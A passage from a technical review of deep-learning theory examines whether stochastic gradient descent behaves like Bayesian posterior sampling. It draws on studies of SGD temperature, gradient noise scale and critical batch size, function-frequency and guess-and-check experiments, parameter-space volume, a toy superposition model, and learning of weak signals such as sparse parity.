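These measurements test the Boltzmann formula only weakly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues choose T at each learning rate to satisfy the formula's condition, then check that such a T exists and rises with the learning rate. Many smooth curves of loss and entropy would pass this check. Each temperature also describes only the region that one run covered, so it doesn't show whether two separate solutions have odds of R·exp(−δ/T).

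Large language models resemble the narrow network in this respect because their datasets are too big for them to memorize. In single-pass pretraining, each batch is also new to the model, and text is partly unpredictable even for an ideal predictor. The gradients of individual examples therefore keep pointing in different directions, and the temperature stays positive as long as the learning rate does. Fine-tuning a large model for many passes over a small dataset can be closer to the other regime, in which the noise fades.

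### What the measured temperature depends on

In a follow-up, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described...* (2025), Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues calculated the temperature from measured gradient variance instead. Their main experiments added weight decay and used a thin, 43,692-parameter version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. When the weight vector is not rescaled, larger steps lengthen it and weight decay shortens it. If the gradient variance is constant, the temperature should therefore grow only as the square root of the learning rate, and also as the square root of the weight decay.

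The measured temperature generally rose with both learning rate and weight decay. At the strongest weight decay, however, it fell as the learning rate increased from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again, because the gradient variance had also changed.

The most precise measurement compared how strongly the learning rate and the weight decay each change the entropy. The difference between the two effects matched the theoretical prediction to within about 3%. But the prediction would be the same whatever quantity the stationary distribution favors. When the noise is uneven, that quantity is an unknown function of both the loss and the noise, so even an exact value of the temperature T would not be enough to calculate the odds of one set of weights over another from their difference in loss.

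Neither of these studies varied the batch size, so neither tests whether the temperature depends on the ratio η/B. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, define the temperature as η/B, citing earlier evidence that only the ratio matters. They too changed only the learning rate, with batches of four. They trained one layer of a small network to imitate another network of the same shape, 100 times at each setting. The final loss was as low as 10^-7 at some settings, but it rose steeply once η/B reached about 1, above which fluctuations dominated. This shows where noise prevents learning in one small network, but it provides little evidence about temperatures low enough for small loss gaps to matter, because a network that can copy its target exactly loses its noise at those temperatures.

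### Signal and noise in a single step

For language models, researchers more often measure the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed as a way to predict how large a batch is worth using. In its simple form,

noise scale = (variance of one example's gradient, summed over all parameters) / (squared length of the average gradient)

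The squared noise in a batch's gradient equals the squared signal when the batch size B equals the noise scale, and is ten times the squared signal when B is a tenth of the noise scale.

Measuring the gradient's signal and noise takes almost no extra computation. On average, the squared length of a batch's gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient plus the per-example variance divided by the batch size B, so measurements at two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns. Large training runs already produce both measurements, because each processor calculates a gradient on its own share of the batch and these are then averaged into the full-batch gradient.

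In this theory, the largest possible drop in loss from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + noise scale/B), where B is the batch size. Progress per step grows almost in proportion to B at first, then levels off around what is called the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues found useful batch sizes ranging from tens of thousands of images for a standard photograph collection to millions of observations for agents that play the video game Dota 2. They expected complex reinforcement learning to be noisier because the environment is random and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward.

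*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides noise scales from 433 training runs. These include 178 runs that trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale rose as the loss fell and ended between 0.5 and 1 million tokens, so late in such a run the signal and the noise are about equal in a batch of a million tokens. Models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss.

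In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, for another 2 billion tokens each at several batch sizes, and found the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of pretraining, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale of the same models was several orders of magnitude lower.

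Part of this discrepancy comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Aach and colleagues allow a 20% loss of efficiency at the critical batch size, while Merrill and colleagues accept any batch whose loss recovers within the extra training. With the stricter definition, the noise scale of language models was still below the critical batch size, but by much less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier scaling law, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens, or about 1.6 million tokens for a run of 20 billion and 7.9 million for a run of 600 billion.

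The simple noise scale also assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, neither of which holds for language models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats it as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. These figures are rough guides to the noise in one step, perhaps off by a factor of ten or more.

The noise also changes during training. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, moved the weights of untrained language models in random directions and found that the gradient variance increased with the distance from the starting point. The fitted increase was roughly linear in distance for a model with 100 million parameters and proportional to distance to the power 1.49 for a model with 1 billion. Real training paths are far from random, so the variance may grow differently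 along them.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that the noise in a small language model had heavy tails and was proportional in size to the gradient. Exact proportionality would keep the noise scale constant, so it can't hold throughout a run in which the noise scale rises, as Aach and colleagues observed. Still, the heavy tails and the link between noise size and gradient size both contradict the assumption that noise is Gaussian and constant in size, and a single temperature depends on that assumption.

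### What noisy steps cost over a run

When noise exceeds signal in a step, it's tempting to conclude that the step wastes most of its evidence. The theory of McCandlish and colleagues implies the opposite. To reach a given loss with batches of size B, training needs

examples = (smallest possible number) × (1 + B / critical batch size)

With batches a tenth of the critical size, the squared noise in each step is about ten times the squared signal, yet training needs just 10% more examples than the minimum, compared with twice the minimum at the critical size. Small, noisy batches use the data most efficiently because each step starts from more up-to-date parameters. The noise averages out over successive steps, much as it would within one large batch.

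The formula concerns the loss as a whole, to which a tiny advantage contributes almost nothing. The noise scale for a single direction in parameter space is (σ/g)², the same threshold as for a weak constant slope, which was 100 million examples in the earlier case with a loss gap of 10^-6 nats. Removing such a slope would barely change the overall noise scale, so one can't tell from a measured value of a million tokens whether weaker signals are present or whether they add up.

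The overall noise scale gives some indication of how long past examples influence the parameters. Suppose plain SGD has reached equilibrium in a quadratic valley with curvature h in every direction. Each parameter then has variance ησ²/(2Bh). The slope is h times the distance from the minimum, so the average squared slope is ηhσ²/(2B). Dividing σ² by this gives a noise scale of 2B/(ηh), which equals the effective sample size.

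If a language model were in that state, a noise scale of a million tokens would mean that its parameters reflected only about a million tokens' worth of evidence. Counting each token as one training example, a snapshot would need a hundred times as much evidence to show the slope in the example. In a real network, the noise scale mostly reflects steep, noisy directions, and the parameters retain evidence for longer along flatter ones.

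Two observations from Aach and colleagues are consistent with this account. Changing one model's learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed its noise scale by nearly a factor of ten, and rates too low for the batch size increased it. Quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the noise scale nearly unchanged throughout training. These models were trained with a variant of Adam, so the second result agrees with the estimate that temperature depends on η/√B for Adam and on η/B for plain SGD.

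### Noisy runs and the noiseless path

If noise determined which solution training reached, training with more noise should lead to different solutions. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying the batch size for two image classifiers and for GPT-2-small, an early language model. It compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so the comparison did not favor small batches for needing less computation per step.

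When the networks saw the same data many times, the noisier runs often ended with a lower test loss, as earlier researchers had found, but when nearly all the data were new, the less noisy runs were better throughout. For one of the image classifiers, Vyas and colleagues imitated a single pass with ten passes over randomly altered images. With mostly new data, small batches therefore had no helpful implicit bias, meaning a tendency of the training method itself to find better solutions.

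A less noisy run could reach a lower loss because it takes a different route, or because it follows the same route with less jitter. To distinguish the two, Vyas and colleagues trained one network with small batches and another with large ones, then switched the first to large batches. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as the second network's, in some cases shifted in time. Switching from large batches to small ones made the loss jump. Vyas and colleagues call the shared route the "golden path", the path that gradient descent would take without noise.

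They also compared models' predictions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. As a baseline, they used the distance between two low-noise models trained from different random starts. When they trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64, its distance from a low-noise model with the same loss was larger than this baseline. Soon after they increased the batch size to 512, the distance fell to about the baseline.

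For a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, Vyas and colleagues proved that the average of many SGD runs follows exactly the path of gradient descent without noise. Even strong noise therefore doesn't change how far a weak, steady slope moves the average. The proof doesn't cover loss landscapes with several minima, and they acknowledge that noise can help SGD escape sharp minima in toy problems.

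The experiments are evidence against the idea that temperature determines which function a network learns in single-pass training. In these runs, an eightfold difference in batch size mainly changed the loss while the noise was present, and had little lasting effect on the predictions, as one would expect if such runs end long before the parameters reach equilibrium between separate solutions.

But the comparison is too coarse to show what happens to a very small advantage. If one solution predicts perfectly and another loses 10^-6 nats per example, the average total variation distance between them is at most about 0.0007. Noisy and noiseless runs could choose between two such solutions at different rates, and the distance between independently trained models would easily hide that difference. The results also don't favor exact Bayesian updating over another process that follows the path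 of gradient descent.

### Lowering the learning rate at the end

Developers usually lower the learning rate before training ends. In the simplest model, T falls in proportion to η. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found lower temperatures at lower learning rates in the narrow network, which supports the direction of this effect. However, they used a fixed rate in each of these runs, so they didn't measure the temperature while the rate was falling.

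Some developers of language models keep the learning rate constant for most of a training run and then reduce it quickly. Wen and Li (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, observe that the loss stays high during the constant stage and falls sharply during the reduction. They suggest that the loss landscape resembles a river valley, where parameters at a high learning rate bounce between the steep sides but still move quickly along the river. When the rate falls, the parameters sink towards the river, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they had already made along it.

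This explanation is a conjecture about real language models, but the batch-size experiments of Vyas and colleagues support it. They kept the learning rate fixed and reduced the noise by increasing the batch size, and the loss fell just as sharply. The noise floor during the constant-learning-rate stage therefore seems to hide a good deal of accumulated learning without destroying it.

A lower temperature also gives a small loss gap more weight. In the worked example with a million parameters, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a gap of 10^-7 count as 200 nats instead of 20, enough in equilibrium to outweigh a prior ratio of 2^100. But SGD also crosses barriers much more slowly. A barrier of 10^-8 nats takes about 460 steps to cross at the higher rate and about 300 billion at the lower one. Even on a slope with no barrier, each step is a tenth as long. So the final reduction can make a weak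 preference visible within a valley, but by then SGD is too slow to move the parameters to another valley.

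## Experiments comparing trained networks with Bayesian samples

Researchers can also compare SGD with Bayes' rule without measuring a temperature. They train the same network many times from random starts, record how often each solution appears, and compare these frequencies with posterior probabilities. A network usually has far too many solutions to count, so researchers have used small test sets, few training examples or very simple networks.

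### How often training finds each function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, began with a network that has seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 10^38) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The counts fit a formula in which the most common function takes about 1% of the samples and the r-th most common takes 1/r of that. If the formula holds for all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of answers.

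To see whether training follows the same probabilities, Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a target function, trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs and recorded the function each run ended with. They calculated the posterior from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly describes a randomly initialized network in the limit of infinite width. Averaged over many training sets, the probability that training ended with a given function agreed closely with that function's posterior probability, with some scatter.

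This was an easy test because each training set fixed 118 answers, leaving only 1,024 functions that fit. Plain SGD failed to reach zero training error, so the comparison used Adam and a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples where the network does worst. The correlation also depended on the assumed prior, becoming much weaker when Valle Pérez and colleagues reduced the scale of the prior's weights from 10 to 1.

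Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to ordinary datasets. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function by how it classified 100 further images, which gives 2^100 possible functions.

To estimate the probability that SGD finds a function, they drew random initial weights, trained until the first pass through the data with no training errors, and recorded the 100 answers. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each set of answers appeared. For the posterior, they drew a million sets of answers from the matching Gaussian process. They could draw these samples directly when the loss was squared error. With cross-entropy, they had to approximate the posterior probabilities, and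 the agreement with SGD was somewhat looser.

With squared error, SGD had an average error of 1.88% on the 100 images, and the posterior samples had an average error of 1.61%. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both distributions, and each function's probability typically differed between the two by less than a factor of ten.

Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer, yet both methods averaged fewer than two. The number of bad functions therefore barely affects which function SGD finds, because random weights rarely produce most of them. This supports weighting functions by the volume of parameters that produce them.

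Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the chances of error on the separate images. The match between the two distributions across hundreds of functions is therefore less surprising than it appears. It mostly means that networks trained with SGD and those sampled from the posterior tend to misclassify the same images, which is a comparison of about 100 error rates.

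SGD also ends in functions that are rare under the posterior more often than an exact Bayesian sampler would. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the posterior sample but only 97.70% of the SGD runs. If the two distributions were identical, these shares would be about equal, since both samples contained a million draws.

The correlation also held for convolutional networks classifying pictures of clothing, a recurrent network classifying film reviews, and a small dataset with 34 numerical features. It became tighter as the training set of digit images grew from 1,000 to 20,000.

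### Where the agreement weakens

Changing the batch size noticeably shifted the probabilities of the functions. With Adam and cross-entropy, the average error on the digits was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the largest batches reduced the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared error, however, larger batches led to better generalization. More noise therefore doesn't consistently move training towards or away from functions that generalize well.

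The choice of optimizer had similar effects. Adam and Adagrad gave nearly the same distribution, while two other variants formed a second group. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled one of those variants with batches of 128. Mingard and colleagues treat all these shifts as second-order effects. That is reasonable if the question is why networks generalize at all, but a shift that looks small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude can still double the error rate.

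Training with extremely small steps gave a narrower distribution of functions. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from this limit, which the theory of very wide networks describes. The functions in those samples accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the posterior samples. The researchers suspect that the tiny learning rate narrowed the distribution, but they did not establish the cause.

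The agreement broke down most clearly when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The average test error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior samples. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior sample, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended in one of them.

Mingard and colleagues explain this by relating two kinds of volume. A function's posterior probability reflects the volume of parameters that produce it, while its probability under SGD reflects the size of its basin of attraction. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the functions with the largest volumes will probably also have the largest basins. With random labels, the volumes differ less, so the details of the training path have more influence. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce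 most often are also the ones evolution tends to reach first. Neither process has to reach equilibrium for this to happen, so the explanation can apply to their experiments, which stopped training as soon as the errors disappeared.

### Why zero training error is a limited test

These experiments have the same limitation as the results on drawing posterior samples by gradient descent. They keep only networks that make no training errors, and in the basic version of the Bayesian calculation all such functions have the same likelihood, so their relative posterior probabilities depend only on the prior. Agreement between the trained networks and the Bayesian samples means that SGD roughly preserves prior ratios among functions that fit equally well, but it doesn't show how SGD treats functions whose losses differ slightly.

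Direct counting also covers only ratios up to about 2^20, because a function with a probability far below one in a million will usually not appear in a million runs. Extending the result to 2^100 assumes that SGD and Bayesian sampling still agree on functions that nobody has seen SGD find, and SGD's excess of rare functions is a reason to doubt this. Language models never reach zero training error, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

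### Guessing weights at random

Another way to separate the architecture's influence from SGD's is to find networks without SGD. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. This method, called guess-and-check, is an exact Bayesian sampler if perfect fits have likelihood 1 and everything else has likelihood 0. With few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD, and so were networks found by another gradient-free method. The results suggested that solutions that generalize well occupy most of the low-loss volume, and that the optimizer matters little.

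Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this result to a poor starting distribution. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces very large outputs. Once such a network classifies its examples correctly, it is already very confident, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish and SGD stops improving. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start reached 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialization, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy didn't change, because scaling a layer's weights doesn't alter which class these networks choose.

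Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These already classified all the training images correctly, but SGD improved the test accuracy of almost every one, and the results looked like those from an ordinary start. SGD therefore moved from typical networks that fit the training images perfectly to a much rarer kind. It could still change the weights because a network can classify every image correctly and have a nonzero loss. For example, if a network gives the right digit a probability of 51%, its loss on that image is 0.67 nats, and SGD can reduce it further.

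Guess-and-check counts all networks that classify the images correctly equally, however confident they are, whereas Bayesian sampling with the cross-entropy loss would favor the more confident ones. The likelihoods of two networks that fit all 16 images can differ by at most a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000, because each correct answer has a probability of at least one half. SGD has no such limit because it reuses the same images in every pass. The experiment shows that SGD differs from a sampler that ignores confidence, but not how much of the difference would remain if the sampler used the full loss.

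Varying the network's size gives clearer evidence that SGD itself affects generalization. As Peleg and Hein made networks wider, SGD generalized better, while the accuracy of guess-and-check and its chance of finding a perfect fit hardly changed. The wider SGD networks had larger margins, meaning that an image had to change more before the network's answer flipped. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and SGD no better or worse, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. These patterns held in three kinds of network, but the tasks had only two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

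*Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that the result of Chiang and colleagues also holds with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but disappears with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Random weights therefore generalize well only because ordinary architectures turn most of them into simple functions.

### More training examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied random solutions for training sets of up to 600 images. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated how many settings of the weights have each combination of training and test accuracy. They did this with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to accept later moves there. Once the walk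 visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give an estimate of how many networks have each combination. The longest runs took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, test accuracy clustered tightly around one value, so a network chosen at random from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this value with the average accuracy after gradient-based training for the base network, which has about 76,000 weights.

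| Dataset | Training images | Random perfect fit | Gradient descent on all the data | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the training set grew, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein with work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many of Yang's models, typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD, although in one case their advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

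The conclusion depends on how we measure gradient descent's advantage. If we compare error rates instead of subtracting accuracies, random fits to 30 digits make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all the data, and random fits to 600 digits make 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The data therefore support a shrinking gap in percentage points, but not a general rule that training becomes equivalent to random sampling. The comparison also may not carry over to ordinary networks, because networks with binary weights need a special training method.

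A theoretical result may explain why volume should become a better guide with more data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that, under its conditions, networks that generalize badly are likely to make up only a small share of the volume of networks that fit the training data perfectly. Pakman and colleagues explain this using p, the probability that a random network computes the target function. Guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs grows with ln(1/p).

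As in the Bayesian benchmark, a modest amount of data is enough to identify a solution with a probability of only 2^-100. Finding that solution by random search, however, would take about 10^30 guesses. Gradient descent makes the search feasible by following the slope of the loss, but this may lead it to different solutions from those a random search would find.

### Sampling from the full posterior

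Guess-and-check uses a crude likelihood, so a fuller test requires sampling from a posterior based on the actual loss. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues sampled approximately from such posteriors for image and text classifiers and found that the sampled networks predicted worse than networks trained with SGD. Using a cold posterior improved the predictions. Mingard and colleagues cite this as a case where Bayesian sampling and SGD differed more in finite networks than the infinite-width approximation had suggested.

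Izmailov and colleagues got a different result in 2021 using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes much more computation and uses all the training data at every step. Together, their posterior samples predicted better than a network trained with SGD, and cooling the posterior helped little. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. The copies carry some extra information that the usual likelihood leaves out, so giving each original image more weight can partly correct for this.

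In their work, however, the predictions of groups of independently trained networks still differed measurably from those of the posterior, so SGD was not an exact sampler. Later work still finds the cold posterior effect, for which several explanations have been proposed.

When solutions differ only slightly in loss, prediction quality is a poor test of whether networks are sampled with the right probabilities. Averaging over many networks can improve predictions even if each was sampled with the wrong probability, and two samplers could predict equally well even if one sampled a rare solution a thousand times as often as the other did. If SGD resembles a cold posterior, the same data could overcome a larger prior ratio than under exact Bayesian updating, provided SGD can reach the better solution.

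### Local volume and poor generalization

Measuring the volume around a trained network avoids having to find it by chance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the odds of finding Pythia 31M by chance at one in 10^360,000,000, which they compare to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

Those odds amount to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. This is possible because training can move weights far from the values that initialization usually produces, but it may also mean that the estimate of the volume is still too small. The figure also depends heavily on how similar two networks must be to count as equivalent. In the measurements, volume was roughly proportional to the allowed difference in predictions raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Halving the allowed difference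 from 0.01 to 0.005 nats would therefore subtract about 11 million nats from the log-volume of a model with 31 million parameters.

Comparisons between networks under the same rule are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They added a term to one network's loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of "poison" images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training data well, but the poisoned one generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. The volumes differed even when they were measured using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

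For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the other network, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison images began to diverge strongly. Local volume generally shrank as networks learned more. In Pythia, it dropped rapidly early on and then declined smoothly.

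These results fit the idea that architectures give more volume to solutions that generalize, but they are weaker evidence that SGD selects solutions by their volume. SGD easily reached the small-volume solution once the loss rewarded it, and the experiment didn't include a reward weak enough to show when the difference in volume would outweigh it. Each volume estimate also depends almost entirely on the largest of the sampled directions, and the error in the estimates could differ between the two networks.

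Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but don't claim to have confirmed any version of it. Testing the strong version would require comparing points within a region as well as between regions. For the basin version, they suggest measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given trained behaviour. The probability of starting in that set would be almost exactly the chance that training produces the behaviour, so one could compare it directly with the local volume of the result.

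Scherlis and Belrose also expect the optimizer to matter. Adam partly resembles natural gradient descent, and they suggest that such methods generalize worse because they undo some of the advantage that simple functions gain from occupying more of parameter space. Mingard and colleagues' experiments give this little support. They tested Adagrad, which also adapts its step sizes, on the digits with squared error. When trained for longer, it averaged 1.53% errors, against 1.88% for plain SGD, and it matched the posterior about as closely as SGD did.

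### Polygons in a toy model

With a very small network, researchers can compare SGD and the posterior when solutions do differ in loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, so the network can store more inputs than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition. It assigns each input an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

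The hexagon has an average squared error of 0.0482, compared with 0.0687 for the pentagon. Under the likelihood that Chen and colleagues use, the hexagon's loss is lower by about 0.01 nats per example. The pentagon occupies more of parameter space, because the two weights and the bias (a constant added to the output) for the neglected input can vary without affecting the loss. These three free directions lower its local learning coefficient λ from 8.5 to 7. The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

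They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20, for 225,000 steps. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. The losses at the plateaus matched those of the polygons that dominate the posterior, and the estimated λ increased at each drop. SGD moved from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss, just as the posterior does with more data.

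But SGD did not make all the same transitions. Runs that started near a square moved through several kinds of square, and some continued to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a better bias for the neglected input. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already favored the hexagon at this number of examples. A second set of 400 runs, started from posterior samples for 100 examples, passed through the same kinds of plateau. The missing transition may require crossing a barrier or a long distance in parameter space, or it may be too unlikely to occur in runs of this length.

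The gap of 0.01 nats is 10,000 times the gap of 10^-6 in the earlier calculations. It moved the posterior after fewer than 1,000 examples, but SGD did not respond to it even while using every example thousands of times. So, at least in this model, more passes through the data are not equivalent to more evidence in Bayes' rule.

Chen and colleagues propose a "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", in which every transition that SGD makes has a counterpart in the posterior at some amount of data, but the posterior can make transitions that SGD does not. Most of the transitions they observed fit this hypothesis, and their analysis of two others was inconclusive. They chose the starting squares to make transitions easy to observe, so the runs don't show how often SGD would fail to reach the hexagon from an ordinary random start.

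## Experiments on signals far weaker than the noise

The polygon network never moved from its pentagon to its hexagon despite a gap of 0.01 nats, possibly because no downhill path connected them. Where such a path exists, the effect of a weak slope should accumulate until it exceeds the gradient noise. Several experiments test parts of this claim, although most were designed for other purposes.

### Learning in the small part of the gradient

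During training, the loss is steep in a few directions of parameter space and almost flat in the rest. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that a classifier's gradient soon lies almost entirely in the k steepest directions, where k is roughly the number of classes, and suggested that learning may happen there. If so, weak signals in the flatter directions would hardly matter.

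In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this by removing part of each update. They trained small networks on 5,000 images of digits, 5,000 photographs and 1,000 sentences. Once the steep directions held at least 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in two separate runs. One moved only in the steep directions, which they recalculated at every step, and the other moved only in the remaining directions. The loss in the steep-only run stopped falling and slowly rose. The other run learned as fast as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update.

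Noise explains this result. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on all the data, the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing in the steep directions, and it pointed in them again when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

Their toy model shows how this can happen. The average loss is ½(1000x² + y²), a narrow valley whose floor slopes gently along y. The losses of the two training examples differ from this average by +100xy and −100xy. On the valley floor at y = 0.5, each example pulls x with a strength of 50, in opposite directions, while the slope along the floor is only 0.5. The noise keeps SGD about 0.01 away from the floor. At that distance, the average gradient is 10 across the valley and 0.5 along it, so the component across the valley is 99.9% of the gradient's length. The pulls across the valley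 cancel over time, and y keeps shrinking.

The optimizer also affects how quickly weak signals in flat directions move the parameters. For the sentence classifier, Song and colleagues calculated effective learning rates for the steep and flat directions by dividing the movement in each group by the gradient there. Plain gradient descent had a rate of 0.01 in both. Adam with momentum averaged 0.0004 in the steep directions and 2.7 in the flat ones, so for the same gradient it moved along flat directions about 270 times as fast as plain gradient descent.

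Later work mostly agrees. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the flat part of the update changed the speed of training, while rescaling the steep part mainly affected its stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training without the steep directions from the start often matched SGD's accuracy but frequently diverged at higher learning rates. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), training restricted to the "bulk" failed. This seems to conflict with the other results, but the paper defines the bulk by how changes in the initial parameters affect the final ones, not by the steepness of the loss.

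So noise can make up most of the gradient without determining what the network learns. But the signal in these experiments was not very weak. The steep and flat parts of a gradient are at right angles, so when the steep part has 95% of the gradient's length, the flat part still has 31%. The flat part also accounted for nearly all the remaining progress on the task, whereas closing a loss gap of 10^-6 nats would be a tiny fraction of that progress.

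### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity problem, the signal is weak from the start. Each input is a list of n random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner must find which k. Partial knowledge doesn't help, because the product of any wrong set of signs is uncorrelated with the label, even if the set contains all but one of the right signs.

Solving the problem takes very little data. With n = 31 and k = 4, there are 31,465 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A learner that checks every set, as exact Bayesian updating does, has a 99.9% chance of finding the right one within 25 examples.

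In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small networks to compute the parity of two to four signs out of 10, 20 or 30. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024. With the best of four learning rates, SGD solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The loss typically stayed flat for most of training and then fell suddenly.

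Barak and colleagues found several signs that SGD was not searching at random, although such a curve looks like a random search that eventually succeeds. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would in a random search. The time to success depended strongly on the initial weights and much less on which examples SGD drew. The speedup from widening the network levelled off, whereas a random search would have sped up in proportion to the width.

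The average gradient contains a faint signal from the first step. Barak and colleagues calculate it for a single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for each input sign measures how the label multiplied by that sign correlates with whether most of the signs in the input are positive. If the sign belongs to the right set, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 signs; otherwise, the product has k + 1 signs. When k is even, the majority correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant signs have slightly larger gradients.

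The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), ignoring constant factors, which is 1/173 for n = 31 and k = 4. The noise in a single example's gradient is about 1, so the threshold (σ/g)² for a weak slope is about n^(k−1), or 30,000 examples. That is about 1,200 times as many as the learner that checks every set needs.

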